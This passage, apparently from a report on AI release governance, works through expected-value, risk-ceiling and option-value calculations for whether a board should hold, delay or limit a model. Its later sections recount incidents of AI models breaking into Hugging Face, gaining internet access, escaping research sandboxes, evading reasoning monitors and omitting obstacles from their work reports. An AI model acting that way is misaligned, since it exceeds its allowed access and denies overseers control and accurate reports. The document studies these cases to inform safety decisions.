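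Acting on a false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision. Hansen and Tickner think it is far from obvious, even in hindsight, that Ford was wrong to act on what scientists knew at the time. A board that holds back a model and later learns it was safe may likewise have made the right decision on the evidence it had.

Another of the four cases is closer to a product release. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated canned bacon after animal studies appeared to show harm. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat. By one official estimate, irradiating 10% of US poultry would have saved up to $50m a year. Consumers lost little, however, because producers could make food safe in other ways. A company that holds back a model should expect the loss to be small if users have a good substitute and larger otherwise.

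Hansen and Tickner's numbers don't fully support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with misses and that fear of them is misplaced. The 88 cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation, so four out of 88 measures how often those critics were demonstrably right, not the share of all precautionary decisions that were mistaken. The review also didn't count misses in the same way. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that the review counts a scare only if it led to preventive action. That restriction is fair in a study of regulation, but it leaves out products that companies abandoned because they feared lawsuits.

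The 67% requirement matters more. It puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a regulation was unnecessary, so unsettled cases are not counted as false alarms. If all of them turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to about 33. False alarms about AI models would be undercounted in the same way, because a harmful release leaves victims and leads to an investigation, while a board that holds back a model may never find out whether it was safe.

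### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Precaution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Utilities burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) tried to count the resulting deaths in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. They found that people used less energy after prices rose and that more people died during very cold weather.

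Japan's regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose more in some places than in others. The economists used these differences to examine how consumption and the number of deaths in cold weather changed with price. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

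In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues compared the effect of prices with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The estimate for the cities alone is slightly lower than those two figures combined. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident within four years therefore depends on extending the result to smaller towns and rural areas, where homes, incomes and winters may differ. The 2019 abstract made that claim, but the revised abstract left it out. The published version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), also dropped the precautionary principle from its title.

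The finding that expensive heating causes deaths is plausible and a serious warning to anyone who assumes a hold does no harm. The comparison with the accident is much weaker evidence against the shutdown. The other reactors were closed to prevent another accident, so the relevant figure is the number of deaths another accident would have caused multiplied by its probability. The study did not estimate that figure. Most of the deaths from the accident also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

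Hansen and Tickner would probably not have accepted the shutdown as a false alarm. They said that critics of the halt in American reactor construction after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had ignored radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear power. But if supporters can cite further risks to justify a precaution, its critics can also count the deaths it causes.

Much of the harm in Japan came from the price of electricity, which the government could have reduced for poorer households in winter without restarting a reactor. A board that withholds a model can sometimes also reduce the resulting harm without releasing it. If the main loss is a delay in drug research, for instance, the company's own staff could run the model for outside scientists under close supervision, as long as the board is satisfied that internal use is safe.

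## Giving irreversible harm extra weight

In the running case, severe harm costs $100bn whether the damage can be repaired within a year or can never be repaired. A board may think permanent damage should count for more, because nobody can correct the mistake later. It can multiply the loss from permanent harm by a factor greater than one, set a ceiling on the probability of such harm, or refuse to trade permanent harm for ordinary benefits at all. For any of these, the board first has to decide which harms count as permanent.

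### What makes harm irreversible

Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost after the board has reversed its decision. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack can restore them from backups, perhaps within a few weeks. Without backups, it might have to repeat years of tests, which would cost so much that the loss would be permanent in practice. Restoring the records won't help a patient who died because doctors couldn't see an allergy warning. One attack can therefore cause both reversible and irreversible harm, and the board should estimate them separately.

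Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the effects of its release. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), anyone can copy them, and the company can't get them back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that the developer can't monitor a published model and that users can easily retrain it. The paper recommends stricter danger thresholds for models whose weights a company intends to publish, such as a threshold set halfway to a human expert's ability.

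*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares types of release by how much harm each would enable relative to public hosted access, which is set at 1. Restricted access scores below 1, and published weights can score above it. Limited release in the running case would score 0.1.

Withdrawing a hosted model only prevents further harm. If criminals used it for three weeks before anyone noticed, the company can't recover the data they stole. Withdrawal may also disrupt hospitals that rely on the model, and it achieves little if someone has already stolen the weights.

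### Multiplying the loss

The simplest way to give permanent harm extra weight is to multiply the loss by a number, k. The argument for doing so is that estimates of damage tend to cover the immediate losses and leave out the years in which people go on living with them. With p as the probability of harm under full release, the expected values in billions of dollars become:

- full release: 1 − 100kp
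- limited release: 0.3 − 10kp
- hold: 0

At w = 50%, the average probability of harm is 2.55%, and hold overtakes limited release once k passes about 1.18. At w = 10%, the average is 0.59%, limited release overtakes full release at a k of about 1.32, and hold overtakes limited release at about 5.1.

| k | Full release is best if w is below | Hold is best if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | 13.8% | 59.2% |
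| 1.5 | 8.5% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 10.2% |
| 10 | never | 4.1% |

Counting permanent harm double changes the decision at both w = 10% and w = 50%. A multiplier chosen without reasons can therefore decide the case, even if the director who suggests it thinks of it as a modest adjustment.

One way to choose a reasonable k is to estimate the harm left out of the original figure. Suppose the $100bn covers only the first year's damage, and another $1bn of damage follows every year after that. If the board discounts future losses at 3% a year, the later damage is worth about $33bn today, so k is 1.33. At w = 10%, this is just enough to change the board's choice from full release to limited release. At a discount rate of 4%, k is only 1.25 and full release is still the best option. Economists disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so even a carefully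 estimated k may not settle a close case.

The multiplier should apply only to the permanent part of the harm. If a fifth of the $100bn is permanent and the board counts that part triple, the total rises to $140bn, the same as applying a k of 1.4 to the whole $100bn.

Some regulators already give extra weight to large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a limit from the Dutch nuclear industry. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people may be at most 1 in 100,000, and that of an accident that kills 100 at most 1 in 10 million. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely, so each death in it counts ten times as much. The extra weight is for the number of deaths, not for irreversibility, since a single death is just as irreversible.

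### Setting a ceiling on the probability

A board that uses a ceiling rejects any option whose probability of permanent harm is above a fixed limit, whatever its benefits. Suppose all the severe harm in the running case is permanent and the ceiling is 1% a year. At w = 10%, full release has an average probability of 0.59% and passes. At w = 50%, its average probability is 2.55% and it fails, but limited release passes at 0.255%. If the board uses the higher-risk group's estimate instead, as in the example of Steel's consistency test, full release fails whatever w is. The board must therefore specify which estimate to compare with the ceiling.

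With a ceiling, the board doesn't have to assign a value to permanent loss, and managers can't justify exceeding the ceiling by forecasting larger benefits. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the ceiling in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a ceiling gives managers a reason to produce low estimates. To make it harder for them to do so, the company can ask different assessors to estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it.

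Economists have developed a similar rule for endangered species. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued that a population can shrink until reversing its decline is no longer economically possible. He proposed a safe minimum standard that would keep the population above that point, which he argued usually costs little compared with the possible loss. Richard Bishop added in 1978 that society should keep to the standard unless the cost is unacceptably large. A board could likewise reject releases above its ceiling unless the lost benefit exceeded a figure set in advance.

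Such exceptions can matter more than the standard. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee that could grant exceptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, largely because finishing it was not worth the remaining cost, but Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. The fish survived because biologists moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere, and it came off the endangered list in 2022. Since the feared extinction never happened, a board should also ask how sure its experts are that a harm would be permanent.

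Bishop had supported his rule with a worst-case argument. In 1991 he and Richard Ready concluded that such an argument could favour either saving a species or letting it die out, depending on how one described the uncertainty. Ciriacy-Wantrup's practical argument for the rule is better: protection is often cheap, though protecting against harm from a valuable AI model may not be.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

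A gambler can win back a small loss but can't keep betting after losing everything. If each release has a 1% chance of causing ruin, a loss from which nobody recovers, then 50 releases have about a 40% chance of causing it at least once, even if each one looks worthwhile by itself. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that society should reserve its strictest precautions for risks of ruin, because later gains can't make up for it.

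Because risk adds up across releases, a board has good reason to limit the total as well as the risk of each release. To keep the total below 1% over 50 releases, it would have to limit each one to about 0.02%. Other companies' models add to the total too. If five companies each made 50 releases at that limit, the total would be nearly 5%.

The total risk can also grow without anyone noticing. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that many developers measure a new model's risk against that of an existing model, sometimes a competitor's. If each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk, ten models add a full point, although no single increase looks large. Raman and colleagues say that a company should not justify releasing a model by comparing it with the company's own previous release.

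The argument does not prove that every risk of ruin is unacceptable. If a company started at 1% and halved the risk with each release, the total would never reach 2%. Even without AI, pandemics and wars could still cause ruin, and better technology might prevent some of them.

### Numerical ceilings proposed for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) stated that no AI developer explicitly set its risk tolerance as a probability of a specific harm. Its example of such a tolerance is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance. OpenAI had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not said what probability of such harm would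 be too high.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries set risk limits by copying them from elsewhere, comparing costs and benefits, or looking at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Copying is the most common method, but existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they range from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 100 billion chance per year.

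Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses nuclear safety to set a limit on the probability of human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable probability of a nuclear meltdown. Since extinction would be much worse, he concludes that its probability should be no higher than 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

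The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If Russell had started from the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage, the same reasoning would have given a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. How far to reduce the starting figure is also a judgement. Extinction would kill about eight million times as many people as an accident with 1,000 deaths, yet Russell requires it to be only 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown.

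Anterola and colleagues use the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. They estimate how much extra cyber harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could cause in a year by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. To keep the expected harm below $1bn, Anthropic would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, which implies about $67bn of harm a year under public access.

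They chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations, and they say the result should not decide whether to release a model. The $1bn in the California law also refers to a single incident, while their estimate covers a whole year. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons.

In the running case, a $1bn limit on expected harm is the same as a 1% ceiling on the probability of severe harm, so limited release meets the limit on either group's estimate. Russell's ceiling would require the board to hold the model even if the lower-risk group were right. But his ceiling is for extinction, and a board shouldn't apply it to a harm from which society could recover.

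Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set these limits. They recommend that the limits inform decisions, but not determine them, until risk estimates become more reliable. For example, a company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or run more tests.

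### Strict priority and tiny probabilities

Under strict priority, the board chooses the option with the lowest probability of permanent harm and considers ordinary benefits only to break a tie. Supporters think some losses are so serious that no amount of profit or convenience can make up for them. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. In the running case, the board would hold regardless of the value of w.

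Strict priority, like the simplest worst-case rule, requires a hold however small the probability of irreversible harm, even if the model could cure a common disease. Hardly anyone decides this way. People drive to restaurants although a crash could kill them, and they don't think this shows contempt for life.

Defenders of strict priority can reply that the board should ignore probabilities below some level. But this turns the rule into a ceiling, and management could then split one risky launch into several smaller ones that each stay below it. US regulators addressed a similar problem with rocket launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Raman and colleagues accept that a small, detectable increase in risk need not be intolerable, so their position is closer to a ceiling than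 the word "absolute" implies.

### Counting the same harm twice

Ordinary expected value can already justify a lot of caution about permanent harm. Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. They found that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might not develop AI that could replace all human labour if some of that risk remained.

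The result can reverse only if people's well-being can rise without limit as they get richer. If, for example, unlimited wealth could make life at most 5% better than it is now, nobody should accept more than a 4.8% chance of losing everything to get it.

A board that adds a multiplier may therefore count the same harm twice. To check, it can ask its directors what figure they would have written if people could repair the damage within a year. If they answer $40bn, the $100bn already includes a multiplier of 2.5 for permanence. Applying 2.5 again would move the board from full release to limited release at w = 10%, and from limited release to hold at w = 50%.

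Supporters of a multiplier can answer that the $100bn figure leaves out losses nobody knows how to price, such as people losing control over their own institutions. This is fair, but the board should then write down what the multiplier stands for, and remove it if someone later adds those losses to the figure. Permanent harm also takes away the chance to change course after learning more. The board should count this lost option value when it considers delay, and not again in the multiplier k.

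### Irreversible harm from holding back

Withholding a useful model can also cause irreversible harm, because patients it could have saved may die. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, since approving a drug can do permanent harm too. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the middle of that decade.

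If the board multiplies permanent harm, it should multiply permanent benefits as well. Suppose half of the $1bn benefit in the running case is lives saved, and the multiplier k is 1.25. At w = 50%, a board that applies k only to the harm from release should hold, because limited release is worth −$19m. If it also applies k to the lives saved, limited release is worth $19m and becomes the best option. If the whole benefit were lives saved, the multiplier would cancel out.

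Those who want extra caution about release can reply that a board can end a hold next month, and that society survives the deaths in the meantime, terrible as they are. After extinction or a permanent loss of human control, nobody could change the policy. This is a good reason to reserve the extra weight for harm from which society can't recover. But most harms that boards discuss, including very large cyberattacks, would then get no extra weight. The $100bn loss in the running case is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so k would be 1 unless the harm included something worse than the lost money.

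## Delaying or limiting a release to learn more

Under every rule so far, the board decides on the evidence it has today, but it can also wait until it knows more. A board that holds a model for three months can still release it afterwards, but it can't undo the effects of a release. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

### Where option value comes from

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher compared developing a piece of wild land with preserving it. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but built-up land can't be made wild again. They showed that if the owner will learn more in the meantime, developing now is the better choice only if it beats preservation by some margin, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. The economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year. He showed that planners who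 replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, because the average leaves out the chance to avoid a mistake later.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 to build and then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 today. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive expected profit.

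The extra $173 comes entirely from the case where the price falls and the manager doesn't build. If the factory were so cheap that the manager would build it at either price, waiting would only lose a year's sales. So waiting is worthwhile only if it will bring information that could change the decision and is worth more than the time lost.

### A three-month test in the running case

Suppose the directors put w at 50%. Their best option today is limited release, which is worth $45m. Then someone offers a three-month test. The test has a 90% chance of giving a bad result if the higher-risk group is right, and a 10% chance if the lower-risk group is right.

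A clean result would lower w to 10%, and the board would choose full release, worth $410m over a year. A bad result would raise w to 90%, and the board would hold, which is worth zero. Each result is equally likely, so the average is $205m. But only nine of the 12 months would remain, which leaves three-quarters of that:

value of waiting = 0.75 × (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.154

Waiting for the test is therefore worth about $154m, more than three times as much as a limited release today. Waiting would still be the better choice if the test took up to about 9.4 months.

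Waiting three months without a test is worth only $34m, because the board then chooses the same limited release with a quarter of the year gone. A weak test is no better. If it flagged 55% of dangerous models and 45% of safe ones, w would move to 55% or 45%, and the board would choose a limited release either way.

| Chance of detecting danger | Chance of a false alarm | Value of waiting three months ($m) | Longest delay worth accepting |
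|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 34 | none |
| 20% | 5% | 43 | 2.6 months |
| 70% | 30% | 54 | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 20% | 72 | 6.4 months |
| 90% | 10% | 154 | 9.4 months |
| 100% | 0% | 338 | 10.8 months |

A test can be worth waiting for even if no result would justify full release. If the 80% test comes back clean, the board will still choose only a limited release. If it comes back bad, the board will hold and avoid the expected loss from a limited release of a model that is probably dangerous.

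A three-month wait isn't quite worthwhile for the weak test from the discussion of the standard of proof, which detects danger only 20% of the time. The two groups may well disagree about which row of the table describes a real test. The testers can gather some evidence by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether the test finds it. A board should ask for this check before it agrees to wait three months for the main result.

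Waiting can also be right when full release already looks good. At w = 10%, full release now is worth $410m, but waiting for the 90% test is worth $523m. As in the widget factory example, the board gives up some expected profit now for the chance to avoid a much larger loss. The board should release the model to everyone immediately only if w is below about 7%, and hold it without testing only if w is above about 93%. The range between these thresholds is this wide partly because the calculation treats the test as free. The calculation also assumes that benefits and risks build up evenly over the year.

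### Limited release while the test runs

The board can allow a limited release during the three-month test, which adds about $11m and raises the total to $165m. This plan is also better than a limited release without the test, however long the test takes, because users would have had only the limited version anyway.

To gain the extra $11m, the board would accept an average probability of severe harm of about 0.06% over the three months, or 0.125% on the higher-risk group's estimate. If the harm would cost more than about $118bn, rather than $100bn, the limited release loses money on average, and the board should hold the model back until the result arrives. Whether the interim risk is acceptable therefore depends on the same judgements about permanent harm as before, and the benefit here is very small.

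A better reason for limited release is that the release itself can produce information. However, the board would learn almost nothing from the absence of a disaster. Even if the higher-risk group is right, there is a 99.875% chance that three months of limited release would pass without severe harm, so a trial without severe harm would lower w from 50% to about 49.97%. The board would have to look at smaller and more frequent events, such as attempts to misuse the model or cases where it exceeded its instructions.

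What a board can learn from a limited release depends on who gets the model. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, reserves its most capable hacking configuration for vetted users. Vetting lowers the risk, but months of good behaviour by security professionals reveal little about what criminals would do. A trial with vetted users is more informative if the fear is that the model itself will misbehave, since it may do that for honest users too.

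### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model could continue a passage of text convincingly, and OpenAI feared that people would use the largest of its four versions to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published only the smallest version when it announced the model in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

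*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's plan to release the model in stages. The intervals between stages gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse and outside researchers time to study the model. A Cornell University group tested how credible readers found the model's text, and a Middlebury Institute group examined whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, the Cornell group had found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

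The credibility study could have changed the decision, because a large jump between versions would have been a reason to stop. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, since nobody can reliably count the spam that a published model has written. Because OpenAI published each version's weights, it could withhold the next version but couldn't recall the ones it had already released.

A delay can also lose its effect if someone else releases a similar model. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI published the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. After that, withholding OpenAI's model no longer kept the public from having one like it. Few outsiders could afford to copy a leading model today, but a competitor might release its own.

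### The delays Kolter's committee requested

Zico Kolter testified about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, that some of those requests had also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

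The informal requests resemble the use of option value, because the committee asked a question and the release waited for the answer. But it isn't clear from public information which models the committee delayed, what it wanted to find out, or whether any answer changed a decision. If none did, the delays at most allowed time for repairs.

Not For Private Gain reported the testimony before OpenAI's September pause and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither can be one of the two. OpenAI presented both of these decisions, and its August pause, as company decisions. All three show what a delay can achieve, but they are not evidence that a board committee used its powers.

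### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In this kind of training, a model improves by trial and error and earns rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations then continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI had separately slowed work on Astra, which was not involved in the attack, and Axios reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay.

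OpenAI used the two weeks mainly for repairs. The company later said it had tightened its training systems' isolation and network controls and expanded monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it held the largest run longer so that it could use smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model does what its developers intend. It restarted the largest run on August 28.

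In the running case, a test changes w, while a repair lowers the probability of harm whichever group is right. The safeguards described earlier, which cut the risk by 90% but reduce benefits by $200m, make full release worth $545m at w = 50%. If they took three months to build, waiting for them would still be worth $409m, far more than waiting for the 90% test. But if the higher-risk group is right and the safeguards only halve the risk, full release loses $455m on average even with them in place. A board that delays for repairs therefore still needs to test whether they worked.

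On September 20, about three weeks after the restart, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it contained the incident. The error had remained even though OpenAI had already spent weeks improving its network controls.

### The September pause

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026), but gave no date.

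During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software it used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. These let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

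This exercise was a much better use of a delay than waiting. Its results could have been bad enough to extend the delay, and it found specific flaws that engineers could fix. It also helped people outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on.

OpenAI itself judged the result, though, and did not describe it publicly until October 23, three weeks after training resumed. On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A board in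 this position could require an outside check of the repairs before training restarts.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The August and September pauses stopped training, but on September 28 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the public release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain explains that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions the board.

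OpenAI had therefore already tested the model, and it used the delay to build a better one. It never released GPT-6.1 and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

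These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it withheld. GPT-6.2 may be much better than 6.1 and still no better than GPT-6. But if models increasingly recognise tests, the results a board waits for will become less useful each time. In the running case, if a test's detection rate fell from 90% to 70% and its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30%, it would lose about two-thirds of its value.

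### Lost benefits and lost time

In the running case, the cost of a delay is the lost share of the year's benefit, which comes to about $34m for each further month once a clean result has lowered w to 10%. In practice, users lose only the difference between the new model and the one they already have. OpenAI's customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra while the company withheld its successor, so they missed only some improvements in getting work done.

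Models also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were released 75 days apart, which is less than the three months the test in the running case would take. By the time the board has the result, management could want to release a different model. The test is more useful if it also applies to the next model, or if the testers can start before training ends.

Safety work has costs besides delay. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring checks every token (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and adds about 20% to the computing a training run needs. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Unlike a pause, the extra computing continues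 for as long as the company trains models.

### Rivals that release first

A competitor may win customers while the board waits. In the running case, waiting three months for the 90% test is not worthwhile if a rival would take more than about 40% of the benefit that remains after the wait.

This worry is realistic, because one company's restraint doesn't oblige another to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic, which had earlier that year weakened its own commitment to pause, insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public.

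A board should ask who bears the loss from a delay. If customers move to a competitor's equally good model, the company loses revenue but the customers lose very little. A board that may consider only the public's interest should ignore most of the lost revenue. But it should count the harm if the competitor's model is more dangerous and would spread further because of the delay. Managers at any company can make that claim about a competitor, so the board should ask when the competitor is likely to release its model, how similar the two models are, and how many customers would switch.

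### What happens to the model in the meantime

Anthropic's warning that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe also applies during a delay. A company spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model under development may be even more dangerous than a released one, since it may not have completed its safety training.

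This matters most after a bad result. Suppose the 90% test comes back bad and the board holds the model, but staff keep using it in ways as risky as a limited release. At w = 90%, the expected harm over the remaining nine months is about $338m, whereas the running case assumes that a hold causes no harm.

Companies can reduce this risk without a complete ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that employees can then connect the model to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The ability to halt a model helps only if somebody notices the problem, and in July OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

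The attack also took place during an evaluation, so testing a model during a delay can cause the harm the board wants to avoid. OpenAI patched a server that its agents had crashed and resumed the tests three days later, on July 7. Its monitors for reading the models' reasoning were not running during those tests. Before a board asks for a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, it should find out where the test will run and who will monitor it.

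### Delays with no end date

Someone can nearly always propose another test. In the running case, after a clean result from the 90% test, the board could release the model to everyone for the remaining nine months, which is worth $308m. Waiting for a second, independent test of the same quality would raise that to $349m, so the board should wait again. But after two clean results, w is only about 1.2%. A bad result on a third test would bring w back to 10%, where full release is still the best option. The third test couldn't change the decision, so the board should refuse to wait for it.

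Tests of the same kind are rarely independent, though, so a different kind of test may be worth the time when a repeat isn't.

A delay without a date also tends to favour whoever is content with the status quo. Opponents of the release can keep asking for more evidence without ever having to win the argument. Managers may also be comfortable with the delay if their staff can keep using the model internally. But if the board sets only a date, it may feel obliged to release the model that day even if the test has failed or isn't finished. OpenAI's September pause ended quickly without a set date, but the company wanted to resume training and had engineers working on the repairs. A board can't count on a quick end when few people are trying to fix the model it is holding back. It needs to set a date to decide again and to know what it will do if the result still hasn't come.

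## How many dissenting experts should trigger the default

So far the board has only had to weigh two groups of experts against each other, but real disputes often don't divide so neatly. We assume here that the board's default is to hold the model. If nine reviewers approve a model and one objects, the board has to know whether that one objection is enough to trigger the default. It could give every expert a veto, require a fixed minimum number of objections, or require a majority to object.

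### Ten reviewers and a choice of triggers

In an invented example, ten reviewers examine a model separately. Each has a 60% chance of objecting if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. Their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If one objection is enough, a dangerous model gets through only if all ten reviewers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But a safe model gets through only if nobody objects by mistake. That probability is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the board holds 40% of safe models. For higher triggers, the board needs the binomial formula:

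chance of exactly j objections = C(10, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(10 − j)

q is 0.6 for a dangerous model and 0.05 for a safe one, and C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of ten. The last column of the table uses the costs from the running case, $4bn for a miss and $0.9bn for a false alarm, and an assumed 50% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Objections needed | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Average loss ($m) |
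|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 99.99% | 40.1% | 181 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 8.6% | 42 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 30 |
| 4 | 94.5% | 0.1% | 110 |
| 6 (majority) | 63.3% | 0.0003% | 734 |

Three dissenting experts is the best trigger if the board's starting probability of danger is between about 5% and 61%. Two is best between 61% and about 98%, and a single-expert veto is best only above that. A majority is best only if the board was already more than 99.99% sure that the model was safe.

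Three objections can outweigh seven approvals because an objection is stronger evidence than an approval. A reviewer is 12 times as likely to object to a dangerous model as to a safe one, but only about 2.4 times as likely to approve a safe model as to approve a dangerous one. If danger and safety are considered equally likely before the reviews, three objections and seven approvals raise the probability of danger to 80%, while two objections and eight approvals lower it to 12%.

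The best number of objections to require also depends on what they trigger. If they trigger only a month's delay, and that is long enough to settle whether the model is dangerous, a false alarm costs $75m instead of $900m, and the best number falls to two.

### One approval or unanimous approval

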